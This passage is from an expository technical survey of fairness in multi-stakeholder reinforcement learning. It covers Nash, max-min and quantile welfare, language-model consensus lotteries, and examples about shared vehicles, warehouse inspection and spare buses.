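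All n terms are nonnegative, so none can exceed n. Taking π to be the policy that stakeholder i likes best shows that J_i(π*) is at least 1/n of i's best possible return. With a fallback, the same argument applies to gains over the fallback, as long as π gives every stakeholder at least their fallback return.

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) states the guarantee as a comparison with the max-min policy, although its proof covers every policy. It also gives an example showing that 1/n cannot be improved. In a version with two stakeholders and one state, the first action gives them rewards of 0.01 and 1, and the second gives 0.1 to each. The max-min policy always takes the second action. The Nash policy takes each action half the time, for returns of 0.055 and 0.55, so the first stakeholder keeps 55% of the best possible return. If we replace 0.1 with ε and 0.01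 with ε², this share approaches 50% as ε shrinks to zero.

### From the sum to max-min

Nash welfare belongs to a family of objectives that researchers first used to share capacity in communication networks. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2024), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent MDP Using Reinforcement Learning*, apply this family to the returns of an MDP. For a chosen α ≥ 0, the controller maximizes Σ_i f_α(J_i), where

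f_α(J) = J^(1−α)/(1−α) if α ≠ 1, and f_α(J) = log J if α = 1.

At α = 0 this is the ordinary sum, at α = 1 it is Nash welfare, and as α grows the solution approaches max-min. Each f_α is concave, so every member of the family gives a convex program over the occupancy measure. On the vehicle's frontier, setting the slope to zero gives J2/J1 = 0.9^(1/α), with these results:

| α | J1 | J2 |
|---|---|---|
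| 0 (sum) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.721 | 0.251 |
| 1 (Nash) | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.487 | 0.462 |
| ∞ (max-min) | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The returns change smoothly with α, whereas under Gini welfare they jump from (1, 0) to the equal split at one critical ratio of the weights. Economists write the same family as p-mean welfare with p = 1 − α. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that the transfer principle requires p ≤ 1. At p = 1, a transfer leaves the sum unchanged.

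Ju and colleagues illustrate the difference between Nash and max-min with two jobs that compete for one machine. Suppose one job earns 10 per hour on the machine and the other earns 1. The Nash solution gives each job half the time, whatever the rewards are. The max-min solution gives the first job only 1/11 of the time, because that makes their earnings equal.

### Solving one ordinary MDP after another

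A general convex solver can handle the Nash program for a small model. For larger ones, the Frank–Wolfe method reduces it to a series of ordinary MDPs with a single reward function, which value iteration can solve. With zero fallbacks, each round has three steps:

1. Compute the current returns J_i and define the combined reward Σ_i r_i(s,a)/J_i. This is the slope of the objective with respect to x(s,a).
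2. Find the best policy for the combined reward, and call its occupancy measure y.
3. Replace x with (1−η)x + ηy, where the step size η is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the vehicle's current returns are (0.3, 0.63). The combined reward is 1/0.3 = 3.33 for staying in A and 1/0.63 = 1.59 for staying in B. The best policy for it is "remain", with returns (1, 0). With a step size of 1/4, the new returns are

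0.75 · (0.3, 0.63) + 0.25 · (1, 0) = (0.475, 0.4725).

One step raises the product from 0.189 to 0.2244, close to the maximum of 0.225. A step size of 1 would have reduced the product to zero, because "remain" gives stakeholder 2 nothing. Step sizes therefore have to be below 1, and they shrink over the rounds.

The method also bounds the remaining error. The logarithm lies below its tangent, so no policy can raise Σ log J_i by more than the best value of the combined reward minus n. At the new point the best value is 1/0.475 = 2.105, so the error is at most 0.105 and the current product is at least e^(−0.105), or 90%, of the best one. As long as no return comes close to zero, the error shrinks roughly as one over the number of rounds.

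### A lottery over texts

Blair and Larson represent each participant by a language model whose prompt contains the participant's written opinion. A separate reference model builds the tree of possible statements by proposing B next tokens at each point, up to a maximum length L. States and actions are the same as in the Safe RLHF case, and each complete path through the tree is one possible statement.

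A participant's utility for a statement X is the probability P_i(X) that the participant's own model gives to it, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the system prints statement X with probability p(X), participant i's expected utility is U_i(p) = Σ_X p(X)P_i(X). The program is then

maximize Σ_i log U_i(p)

subject to p(X) ≥ 0 and Σ_X p(X) = 1.

As before, p(X) is the occupancy of a finished text, and the division formula still applies. In each state, the probability of a token is the total probability of the statements that continue with that token, divided by the total probability of all statements that pass through the state.

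For example, suppose three residents each want a different statement about a street: "Close it to cars", "Close it to trucks" and "Keep it open". Each values their own statement at 0.6 and the others at almost nothing. The best lottery gives each statement a probability of 1/3. The system therefore begins with "Close" two thirds of the time, and then ends with "cars" or "trucks" with equal probability.

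This lottery is in the ex-ante core. Suppose that any coalition of k out of n participants controls a share k/n of the probability and can assign it to any statements. In the core, no coalition can use its share to make one member better off and none worse off than under the full lottery. Always printing "Close it to cars" would fail this condition, because the other two residents could divide their two thirds of the probability between their own statements and both do better.

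The optimality condition implies that the Nash lottery p* is in the core. Suppose a coalition of k members could do better with a lottery p′. Then (k/n) · U_i(p′) would be at least U_i(p*) for every member, and strictly greater for at least one. The k ratios U_i(p′)/U_i(p*) would each be at least n/k, with at least one larger, so their sum would exceed n, which the condition rules out. The proof uses nothing specific to text, so it holds for the Nash policy in any MDP with non-negative returns.

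Blair and Larson checked the property on a synthetic tree with four steps and three possible tokens at each step, which gives 81 texts. For every coalition, they used a small linear program to compute how much its members could gain by breaking away. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery at any level of disagreement. A policy that maximized total utility became very easy to improve on as the participants' preferences grew more extreme. The theorem already guarantees the Nash result, so the experiment is more a check on the implementation than new evidence.

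The main practical limit is the number of possible texts, which is about 10¹⁵ with two options per token and 50 tokens. Blair and Larson suggest choosing whole blocks of tokens at a time, which makes the tree shallower but removes many statements from it. The lottery is then in the core only relative to the remaining statements, and they prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, because a removed statement may be the one that everybody liked. They compare this with an election, in which voters choose among the candidates who ran. But their complaint about the Habermas Machine applies here too, since a language model again determines which statements are available.

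A deeper difficulty is that a fair lottery need not produce a consensus. Suppose two participants each have a favourite 50-token statement to which their own model gives an average probability of 0.5 per token, and both models give a compromise 0.4 per token. Over 50 tokens, each favourite becomes 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000, times as probable as the compromise under that participant's model. A coin toss between the two favourites therefore has a much higher Nash welfare than the compromise, so the system would almost never print the compromise, even though the participants might well prefer it.

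### Experiments with single statements

When a group needs one statement instead of a lottery, Blair and Larson switch from Nash to max-min welfare and search the tree for a text that maximizes the probability assigned by the least satisfied participant's model. All their experiments with real text use this objective, so none of those experiments tests Nash welfare.

The first search method, beam search, keeps the four best partial texts at each step. The second, finite lookahead, examines every continuation a few tokens ahead before choosing the next token. The comparison methods were best-of-N, which samples N complete statements and keeps the one with the best score, and a version of the Habermas Machine that ran on the same small model as the other methods. The score is a perplexity, which is 1 if a participant's model predicts every token with certainty and rises as the text becomes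 less probable. Each statement's score is that of its least satisfied participant.

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and three issues from the Habermas Machine's data, with four or five participants each. An appendix reports a second test on five issues, in which Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements and three different judges scored them. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Method | Main test | Second test, Gemma's score | Second test, Llama's score | Second test, worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
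|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 (main) or 5 (second) | 6.35 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 | – | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Habermas Machine, small model | 9.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

The original Habermas Machine's statements scored 15.69 in the main test, but a different and much larger model wrote them, which may explain part of the gap. Beam search won the main test easily, but the model that guided the search also did the scoring. In the second test, when Llama judged texts that Gemma wrote, even best-of-5 did better than beam search. Sampling 50 statements and keeping the best one beat both search methods on all three measures.

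One of the printed examples gives another reason to doubt the score. Asked whether we live in a golden age of democracy, two of the five participants answered yes. The beam search statement begins, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", while the best-of-4 statement acknowledged both views. Yet beam search scored better on this issue, averaging 3.22 against 8.57 for best-of-4. A statement made of highly predictable words can still contradict a participant it is supposed to represent.

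No people rated the generated statements, but Blair and Larson compared the models' scores with 42 people's ratings of existing statements about abortion. The correlation rose as the models saw more of a person's written opinion, though they describe it as somewhat low even with the full text. They recommend using the outputs as material for further discussion instead of as binding decisions.

### Why a product?

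Mandal and Gan justify Nash welfare with four axioms for ranking policies:

- **Pareto optimality:** a policy that gives someone more and nobody less ranks higher.
- **Independence with neutrality:** the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratios between each stakeholder's returns under them.
- **Anonymity:** swapping the stakeholders' reward functions changes nothing.
- **Continuity:** if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two occupancy measures ranks equal to it.

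They prove that if every state has at least four actions, any measure that satisfies all four axioms is an increasing function of the product of returns.

When all returns are positive, the axioms imply that policies are ranked by the product of their returns. By anonymity, the returns (1, 2) and (2, 1) rank equally. The second pair doubles one return and halves the other, so by the second axiom, such a change doesn't affect a policy's rank, whatever the initial returns. The same holds for any other factor. A series of these changes can make all the returns equal while preserving their product and the policy's rank. By Pareto optimality, policies then rank by this common return, which is larger when the product is larger.

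Max-min welfare violates the first two axioms, and Gini welfare violates the second. In one of Mandal and Gan's examples, two policies have returns of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.375), so max-min ranks the first policy higher. If we multiply the second stakeholder's rewards by four, the returns become (0.5, 2) and (0.75, 1.5), and max-min ranks the second policy higher. The product of the returns ranks the second policy higher in both cases.

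This is an advantage if the factor of four is only a change of units, because a ranking that responds to it would then be arbitrary. But if the second stakeholder really does benefit four times as much, ignoring the factor discards relevant information. The second axiom also assumes that ratios should be measured from zero, so it implicitly treats zero as the fallback.

Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, make the fallback explicit. They consider planners who can measure each person's gains on some scale but cannot compare the scales. If the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on those two outcomes, then by a classic theorem the only acceptable rule is to let one person decide everything. If the ranking may also depend on one fixed benchmark outcome, the acceptable rule is to rank outcomes by the product of gains over the benchmark. Each gain can have its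 own exponent, for example to reflect how many people a stakeholder represents. Requiring anonymity makes the exponents equal.

### What it costs to learn a Nash policy

Mandal and Gan, like Ju and colleagues, also study controllers that have to learn the transition probabilities over many episodes of H steps each. In every episode, the controller estimates the probabilities from past data, plans for the most favourable model consistent with those data, and follows that plan. Ju and colleagues keep this planning problem convex by using one variable for each combination of state, action and next state, which makes the limits on the unknown probabilities linear.

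Regret, the usual measure of a learning method's performance, is the total welfare lost over all T episodes compared with the best policy. For a model with S states and A actions, Mandal and Gan's bound for Nash welfare grows as nH^(n+1)S√(AT), while their bounds for max-min and Gini welfare grow as H²S√(AT) and do not depend on n. They also prove that, for some models, any learning method has a Nash welfare regret of at least about n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT).

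Much of the exponential growth comes from the units. Each return can be as large as H, so the product of the n returns can be as large as Hⁿ. In the models used to prove the lower bound, the best product is about (H/2)ⁿ per episode, and the unavoidable loss, as a share of that product, grows only linearly in n.

Ju and colleagues measure regret in the sum of logarithms instead, and their bound grows as nH²S√(AT)/ε, where ε is the smallest return that any stakeholder can have. They note that the two bounds are not directly comparable. For other values of α, the factor 1/ε becomes 1/ε^α. They remark that this factor falls as α rises, but that is true only if ε is above 1. If someone's return can be very small, a larger α increases the bound. A later case covers methods such as *FairDICE* (2025), which learn Nash policies from fixed data.

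### The fallback decides the split

With Nash welfare, the vehicle's stakeholders would largely argue about the fallback instead of the outcome. Raising stakeholder 1's fallback from 0.2 to 0.4 moves the returns from (0.6, 0.36) to (0.7, 0.27), so stakeholder 1 has a good reason to exaggerate it. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey that covers Nash bargaining among methods for reconciling conflicting preferences, warns that parties may report their preferences strategically to influence the final model.

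The product divides the gains from an agreement, so it cannot correct an unfair fallback, even one that is reported honestly. For example, if the vehicle has always stayed in A and the parties take this as the fallback, then d = (1, 0). "Remain" is then the only policy that gives stakeholder 1 at least the fallback, and it gives stakeholder 2 nothing.

The objection is weaker where everyone can verify what would happen without an agreement. Hall and colleagues give the example of a grid operator who must limit how much power solar producers feed in. The fallback is that they feed in nothing, which no producer can misreport. Backup policies and minimum levels of service can serve as the fallback elsewhere. But Hall and colleagues list the choice of benchmark as an open problem for systems whose conditions change over time, because the operator may not know what the worst attainable outcome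 currently is. For a consensus statement, zero is a reasonable fallback, since without an agreement there is no text.

### A stakeholder who can gain nothing

If a third stakeholder gets no reward from anything the vehicle does, the product is zero under every policy and its logarithm is undefined. Mandal and Gan exclude this case from their guarantee, and Ju and colleagues assume that every reward is at least a small positive number.

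One remedy is to add a small constant to every return. With a constant of 0.01, the third stakeholder no longer matters and the other two get almost exactly (0.5, 0.45). But the constant can leave a stakeholder whose rewards are small with nothing. If stakeholder 2 earned 0.01 instead of 1 for each step in B, the original Nash program would still give that stakeholder half of their best possible return. With 0.01 added to every return, the best policy is "remain", which gives stakeholder 2 nothing.

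A better remedy is to find out first who can gain. For each stakeholder, a linear program computes the highest return they can get without leaving anyone below their fallback. Planners can then drop from the product anyone who cannot gain, while keeping that person's fallback as a constraint. Some policy always makes the remaining product positive, because averaging the occupancy measures from these linear programs gives everyone still in the product a return above their fallback.

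Nash welfare therefore makes an odd jump at zero, since a stakeholder who earns a millionth per step in B is entitled to half of their best possible return, while one who earns exactly zero is entitled to nothing. Max-min welfare treats tiny stakes even more generously. Stakeholder 1 lost over 99% of their best return under max-min in the previous case, compared with 50% under Nash. Either result is hard to defend if the small number means that stakeholder 2 barely cares. If it only reflects a different unit of measurement, the Nash result is the reasonable one. The next case looks at rank-based methods, which don't depend on units.

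## Inspecting warehouses: stakeholders on different scales

Five warehouses share one inspector, who can visit at most one per step. Without inspection, a warehouse can go from normal to risky, and from risky to an incident such as a pest outbreak. Each stakeholder cares about certain warehouses, and some measure their losses in much larger numbers than others. Alamdari and colleagues use this problem to test rules that depend only on how each stakeholder ranks the policies.

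They avoid the numbers because the scale of a reward can be impossible to learn. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. But doubling all the rewards, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the person's best policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from behaviour which version is correct.

### What doubling a reward changes

Suppose stakeholder 2 of the two-district vehicle earns 2 instead of 1 for each step the vehicle stays in B. The Pareto frontier becomes J2 = 1.8(1 − J1), and the rules from the earlier cases respond differently.

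| Rule | J1 before | J1 after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 1 | 0 |
| Max-min | 0.474 | 0.643 |
| Nash, zero fallback | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the sum, the vehicle now drives to B at once instead of staying in A forever. Under max-min, it spends less time in B, because stakeholder 2 now needs less time there to match stakeholder 1. A stakeholder can therefore get more of the vehicle's time by exaggerating their rewards under the sum, or by understating them under max-min. Neither has any effect under Nash welfare.

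### Which comparisons each welfare function assumes

Hall and colleagues describe four levels at which planners might be able to compare people. Each level specifies which changes to the returns must leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged. The level, together with a few axioms, such as that an outcome better for everyone ranks higher, determines the form of the welfare function.

| What planners can compare | Changes that must not matter | Welfare function |
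|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | the same increasing function for everyone | max-min |
| One person's gains with each other, but not with anyone else's | a separate scale and zero for each person | Nash, with a fixed benchmark |
| Gains between people, but not levels | a common scale, a separate zero for each person | sum, possibly weighted |
| Both gains and levels between people | a common scale and zero | average return with an adjustment for inequality, as in Gini welfare |

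The max-min result also needs an equity requirement, because otherwise planners could maximize the median return, for example. Planners can apply max-min without knowing how much anyone gains, but they must know who is worse off. If we add 0.5 to stakeholder 2's original returns, maximizing the sum still selects "remain", but J1 under max-min rises from 0.474 to 0.737.

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of the Nash result in which zero is meaningful for every stakeholder and only the scales are unknown. The product of the returns then needs no separate benchmark, as with the vehicle, where the fallbacks are zero.

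Another remedy is to rescale each stakeholder's returns so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. Max-min on these normalized returns gives the vehicle's stakeholders (0.5, 0.45) in the original units, both before and after the doubling. Hall and colleagues object that normalization makes the ranking of two outcomes depend on other outcomes. In their example, two people bear costs of (2, 4) under outcome x, (4, 2) under y and (3, 3) under z. Both people's costs have a range of 2, so x and y tie when we divide each cost by its range and add. If z costs (1, 8) instead, the ranges become 3 and 6, and x wins with a lower total, 1.33 against y's 1.67, although the costs of x and y have not changed. Hall and colleagues accept this kind of dependence if the designer chooses it deliberately.

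### Ranking policies by volume

Voting rules avoid scales by using only rankings, but the warehouse problem has 6²⁴³ deterministic policies, far too many to list. Alamdari and colleagues instead rank policies by volume. A policy's rank for stakeholder i is the share of the occupancy polytope's volume that gives i no more reward than this policy does. This is the probability that i likes the policy at least as much as one drawn uniformly from the polytope. Rescaling i's rewards doesn't change how i orders the policies, so the ranks stay the same.

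*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) finds a similar difference in networks of agents that influence one another. Doubling an agent's rewards doubles its contribution if the resulting rule uses the size of rewards, but the contribution stays bounded if the rule uses only comparisons.

The vehicle's occupancy polytope is a triangle whose corners are "remain", "relocate" and endless shuttling. J1 is the weight on "remain", so the policies that give stakeholder 1 more than v form a smaller triangle with sides 1 − v times as long. The rank of a return v is therefore 1 − (1 − v)². For both stakeholders, half of the best return has rank 0.75.

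A policy is q-quantile fair if its rank is at least q for every stakeholder. The highest q the vehicle can reach is 0.75, with a policy whose returns are (0.5, 0.45). The max-quantile rule chooses this policy, which here is also the Nash policy.

### Why some policy always reaches 1/e

Alamdari and colleagues prove that every MDP has a policy with a rank of at least 1/e, or about 0.37, for all stakeholders. The policy is the centroid of the occupancy polytope, which is the average of all its points.

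Cutting a triangle through its centroid, parallel to one side, leaves a corner piece with sides two thirds as long as the original's and 4/9 of its area. In d dimensions, the corresponding piece of a simplex has (d/(d+1))^d of the volume, which falls towards 1/e as d grows. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least this fraction of the volume on each side.

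Returns are linear in x, so the policies that are no better than the centroid for a given stakeholder are those on one side of such a cut, and they make up at least 1/e of the polytope's volume. The centroid does not depend on anyone's rewards, so the argument works for any number of stakeholders at once.

No level above 1/e is always possible. Suppose a model has one state and ℓ actions, and each of ℓ stakeholders dislikes a different action. Every policy takes some action at least 1/ℓ of the time. For the stakeholder who dislikes that action, the policy's rank is at most (1 − 1/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which approaches 1/e as ℓ grows. This example reverses the rewards in the one that Alamdari and colleagues give, where each stakeholder *likes* a different action. Their example does not prove the claim, because when there are many actions, a policy that takes them all equally often has a rank of about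 0.63 for every stakeholder.

Quantile fairness comes from work on dividing indivisible goods. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023) showed that a level of 1/(2e) is possible in that setting if a conjecture in combinatorics is true. Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran (2026), in *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible*, raised the conditional level to 1/e and noted that nothing higher is always possible. The result for policies needs no conjecture, because randomization makes the set of options convex.

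### Finding the highest level

The centroid can be wasteful because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants. For the vehicle, it puts a third of its weight on shuttling, and the returns are only (0.33, 0.3). Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the highest q that some policy can reach.

Let v_i(q) be the return that has rank q for stakeholder i. A q-quantile fair policy exists if some x satisfies

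J_i ≥ v_i(q) for every i, the flow constraints and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

A linear program can check whether any policy meets the minimum returns for a given q. If one does, the algorithm tries a higher q, and otherwise a lower one. For the vehicle, q = 0.8 requires J1 ≥ 0.553 and J2 ≥ 0.497. Then 0.9 J1 + J2 would be at least about 0.995, but no policy can exceed 0.9, so q = 0.8 is too high. Starting from the interval between 1/e and 1, ten such tests locate the best q to within 0.001. If several policies reach it, the algorithm chooses the one with the largest sum of returns, which should be normalized so that the choice does not depend on their units.

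Finding v_i(q) is the hard part because it requires computing volumes in many dimensions. A randomized algorithm by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan (1991) approximates them in polynomial time. A simpler method is to draw random policies and count how many give the stakeholder less. With 500,000 draws, the standard error of a rank is at most 0.0007.

The draws must be uniform over the polytope, which is different from drawing each action probability uniformly. For the vehicle, the second method would give the returns (0.5, 0.45) ranks of about 0.74 and 0.79 instead of 0.75 for both. Alamdari and colleagues describe their 500,000 policies only as random.

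### Why votes need integer variables

In approval voting, each stakeholder approves every policy whose rank is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. If α is 0.9, the vehicle's stakeholders approve policies that give them at least 68% of their best return. "Remain" and "relocate" each get one approval, but the policy halfway between them gets none. The number of approvals is therefore not concave, so maximizing it is not a convex program.

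Alamdari and colleagues give each stakeholder a variable a_i, which must be 0 or 1, and solve

maximize Σ_i a_i

subject to J_i ≥ a_i · v_i(α), the flow constraints and x(s,a) ≥ 0,

with returns normalized to start at zero. If the program allowed fractions, it would credit the halfway policy with 1.46 approvals even though nobody approves it.

For α up to 1/e, the problem is easy because everyone can approve the same policy. At α = 1, stakeholders approve only their own best policies, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a 1/n^0.49 fraction of the maximum number of approvals. Alamdari and colleagues prove this by turning any graph into an MDP. Each vertex becomes a stakeholder, and each edge becomes a state in which the controller must favour one of the edge's two endpoints. Two stakeholders can both get their best policy only if no edge joins them, so finding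 the most approved policy means finding the largest set of vertices with no edges between them, which is known to be hard. They also prove that approval voting is NP-hard for every α above 7/8, but have no hardness result for values between 1/e and 7/8.

The Borda count chooses the policy with the largest sum of ranks across stakeholders. As a stakeholder's return rises, the policy's rank for that stakeholder rises at an increasing rate up to a turning point, then at a decreasing rate. If every stakeholder's return is past its turning point, the sum of ranks is concave and a convex program can maximize it. Otherwise the program needs 0–1 variables to record which level each return has reached. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that the Borda problem is NP-hard but do not prove it. They show that a q-quantile fair policy achieves at least q times the best possible Borda score, because its rank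 is at least q for every stakeholder and no rank can exceed 1.

The proportional veto core protects groups as well as individuals by allowing any x% of the stakeholders to veto x% of the polytope. To find a policy in the core, each stakeholder in turn removes about 1/n of the original volume, starting with the policies they like least. The result depends on the order. The returns are (0.29, 0.64) if stakeholder 1 of the vehicle goes first and (0.71, 0.26) if stakeholder 2 does. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to decide which options a society should permit at all, but lets people help to block only options they disapprove of.

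### The warehouse experiment

The warehouse model has 243 states, since each of the five warehouses can be in three conditions. The six actions are to inspect one of the warehouses or none. Each inspection gives every stakeholder a penalty of 1. An incident at a warehouse gives those who value it a penalty between 100 and 250, multiplied by a personal factor, unless the inspector is there. With five stakeholders, the personal factors range from 0.25 to 5, so scales can differ by a factor of 20.

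One test had five stakeholders, each of whom cared about a different warehouse, and the other had ten, each of whom cared about a random subset of the warehouses. The egalitarian rule was leximin. The table gives averages over ten random instances of each test. The Gini index is zero when all returns are equal, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns.

| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash, 5 stakeholders | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash, 10 stakeholders |
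|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The max-quantile rule produced the most equal returns in both tests, while the sum rule almost ignored one stakeholder. Each rule took less than ten minutes per instance, after less than two hours of sampling in 20 parallel processes.

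However, both scores use normalized returns, which remove the personal factors. This favors rules that do not depend on scale over the sum and the egalitarian rule, which had to work with the raw numbers. If the factors reflect real differences in how much people lose, planners may want them to count, in which case the normalized scores are the wrong test.

The experiment also omits the obvious scale-free competitors, Nash welfare and max-min on normalized returns. With each stakeholder's worst return as the fallback, the Nash program maximizes the quantity reported in the two Nash columns, so no other rule could score higher in those columns, and it requires no volumes.

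Ranks become less informative as models grow. Suppose a model has 243 states that are always equally likely, and a stakeholder likes one of two actions in each. Most random policies take the liked action close to half the time. A policy that takes it 60% of the time beats all but about one in 30 million of them, so it ranks almost the same as the stakeholder's best policy. A sample of 500,000 would probably not distinguish the two. Alamdari and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the sampled returns, so their comparisons of good policies may depend heavily on the curve's shape where there were few or no samples.

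### Copies of an action change the ranks

Volumes also depend on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose the vehicle has two identical ways to stay in A, such as parking on the left or right side of the street. The stakeholders can still get the same returns, but the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, in which a larger share of the policies favours stakeholder 1. This changes the ranks of the returns (0.5, 0.45) from 0.75 for both stakeholders to 0.5 for stakeholder 1 and 0.875 for stakeholder 2.

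The max-quantile rule equalizes the ranks by moving the returns to (0.653, 0.313), so a meaningless distinction between actions reduces stakeholder 2's return by about 30%. With ten identical ways to stay in A, the returns would be about (0.90, 0.09). Whoever writes the list of actions could therefore decide who gets the vehicle. Nash welfare and max-min on normalized returns don't have this problem, because copying an action doesn't change the possible returns.

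Voting theorists call the missing property independence of clones, and the ordinary Borda count lacks it too. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the standard way of fitting reward models for language models has a similar weakness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that a language model can word one answer in many ways, and that the number of variants can affect the rewards. Procaccia and colleagues reduce the problem by giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others.

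If an MDP's duplicate actions are exact copies, merging them is enough. A more general solution is to measure volumes in the set of possible return vectors (J₁, …, Jₙ) instead of the occupancy polytope. Copying an action does not change this set, and rescaling one stakeholder's rewards stretches it without changing shares of its volume. The set is convex, so the centroid argument still guarantees a level of 1/e. With two stakeholders, it guarantees 4/9, however many states the model has. The drawback is that adding a stakeholder can change everyone else's ranks.

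## Sharing spare buses: average outcomes and actual outcomes

A transit operator has 13 buses. Six serve a city and three serve its suburb, and each day the operator decides where to send the four spares. Hall and colleagues simulate this problem to show that "fair" can mean treating the two zones equally on average, over all possible weeks, or treating them equally in the week that actually happens.

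An occupancy measure gives the probability of each state and action at each step, but it does not show whether the zone that did badly on Monday also did badly on Tuesday. A program over occupancy measures can therefore evaluate expected returns, or rewards one step at a time, but not the total that a stakeholder receives in a single run.

### Four ways to order the same operations

The planner must add rewards over time, average them over chance, and combine them across stakeholders with a welfare function W. Swapping the sum and the average when they are consecutive doesn't change the result, but swapping W with either one usually does, so there are four different rules. In the table, r^t is the list of all stakeholders' rewards at step t, and the abbreviations come from Hall and colleagues.

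| Rule | What the planner maximizes | Program over occupancies |
|---|---|---|
| Average step (SCE) | Σ_t W(E[r^t]) | convex if W is concave |
| Actual step (SEC) | Σ_t E[W(r^t)] | linear for any W |
| Average total (CES) | W(E[Σ_t r^t]) | convex if W is concave |
| Actual total (ECS) | E[W(Σ_t r^t)] | none |

The unknowns are the probabilities x_t(s,a) for each step t, as in the road program that planned year by year. Under the actual-step rule, W(r(s,a)) is a fixed number for each state and action, so the planner can compute it in advance and treat it as a single reward. The otter and abalone model that took the smaller reward at each step used this rule. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends it when some combinations of rewards are dangerous at the moment they occur.

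The average-step and average-total rules apply W to expected rewards, which are linear in x_t. With max-min welfare, both rules give linear programs. The max-min, Gini and Nash programs in the earlier cases all used the average-total rule. If W is a plain sum, all four rules agree.

### Two tasks and two agents

An example from Hall and colleagues shows how far the rules can differ. A controller twice assigns a task either to one of two agents or to both. An agent that does the task alone bears a cost of 10, and the other bears none. If they split it, each bears a cost of 8. The aim is to minimize the largest cost.

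| Policy | Average step | Actual step | Average total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both tasks | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Take turns | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Flip a coin for each task | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Flip one coin for who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Taking turns costs 20 under both step rules because one agent bears a cost of 10 on each task and later compensation doesn't count. A coin flip lowers the average-step cost to 10, since each agent's expected cost is then 5 per task. It does not lower the actual-step cost, because one agent still does the whole task. Splitting is best under the actual-step rule and worst under both total rules.

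The two coin-flip policies differ only in the last column. With a separate flip for each task, half the time one agent gets both tasks and bears 20. Otherwise each agent bears 10, so the largest total averages 15. With a single flip for the order, each agent always bears 10.

Yet both policies have the same occupancy measure, because each agent has a 50% chance of getting each task. No function of the occupancy measure can score one policy 15 and the other 10, so no program over these occupancies can apply the actual-total rule.

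### A typical week and a busy week

In the bus study, a bus takes 60 minutes to complete its route. The average wait is half the time between buses, which is 5 minutes with six buses in the city and 10 minutes with three in the suburb. One spare bus would cut the wait to 4.3 minutes in the city or 7.5 in the suburb. Demand is constant in the suburb but switches at random between moderate and high in the city. After each day, a bus has a 2% chance of needing a day of maintenance if it ran in the city and a 1% chance if it ran in the suburb. A zone's reward is the total waiting time its travellers save compared with the basic service.

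Hall and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of seven days. Maximizing the sum sends more of the spare buses to the city, where more people travel. Max-min welfare narrows the gap between the zones under all four rules, but in different ways.

The average-step and average-total rules favour the city when its demand is high and make up for this by favouring the suburb when city demand is moderate. In a typical week, about a quarter of the days have high demand, and the two zones end up nearly equal. If demand is high all week, there are no moderate days to offset the city's advantage, so a large gap remains.

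The actual-step rule makes the time saved in the two zones equal every day. Each city bus saves more time when demand is high, so the suburb needs more buses to match the city, and the rule moves buses there when the city could use them most. Averaged over the runs, both zones save less time in total than under the other rules.

The actual-total rule tracks what each zone has gained so far and favours the one that is behind. It leaves a much smaller gap at the end of the week than the two average rules do, even in the busy week.

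These results come from a simulation of two zones, so they show how the rules behave but not how much a real city would gain. They also depend on counting the total time saved in each zone. Because the suburb has fewer travellers, equal totals mean a larger saving for each suburban traveller than for each city traveller. An operator who wanted equal savings per person would need a different reward.

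### Adding past rewards to the state

The actual-total rule becomes linear again if the state also records z, the rewards each stakeholder has received so far. At the last step, W(z + r(s,a)) is a fixed number for each extended state and action, so the objective is linear in the occupancies of the extended model for any W. The resulting policy can act differently in the same traffic conditions, depending on which zone has received less reward so far.

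*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step with the change in welfare, W(z + r) − W(z). These changes add up to the final welfare, so a learning algorithm gets feedback at every step without changing the total. The method also allows a second welfare function outside the expectation, and the program stays convex because this function is concave.

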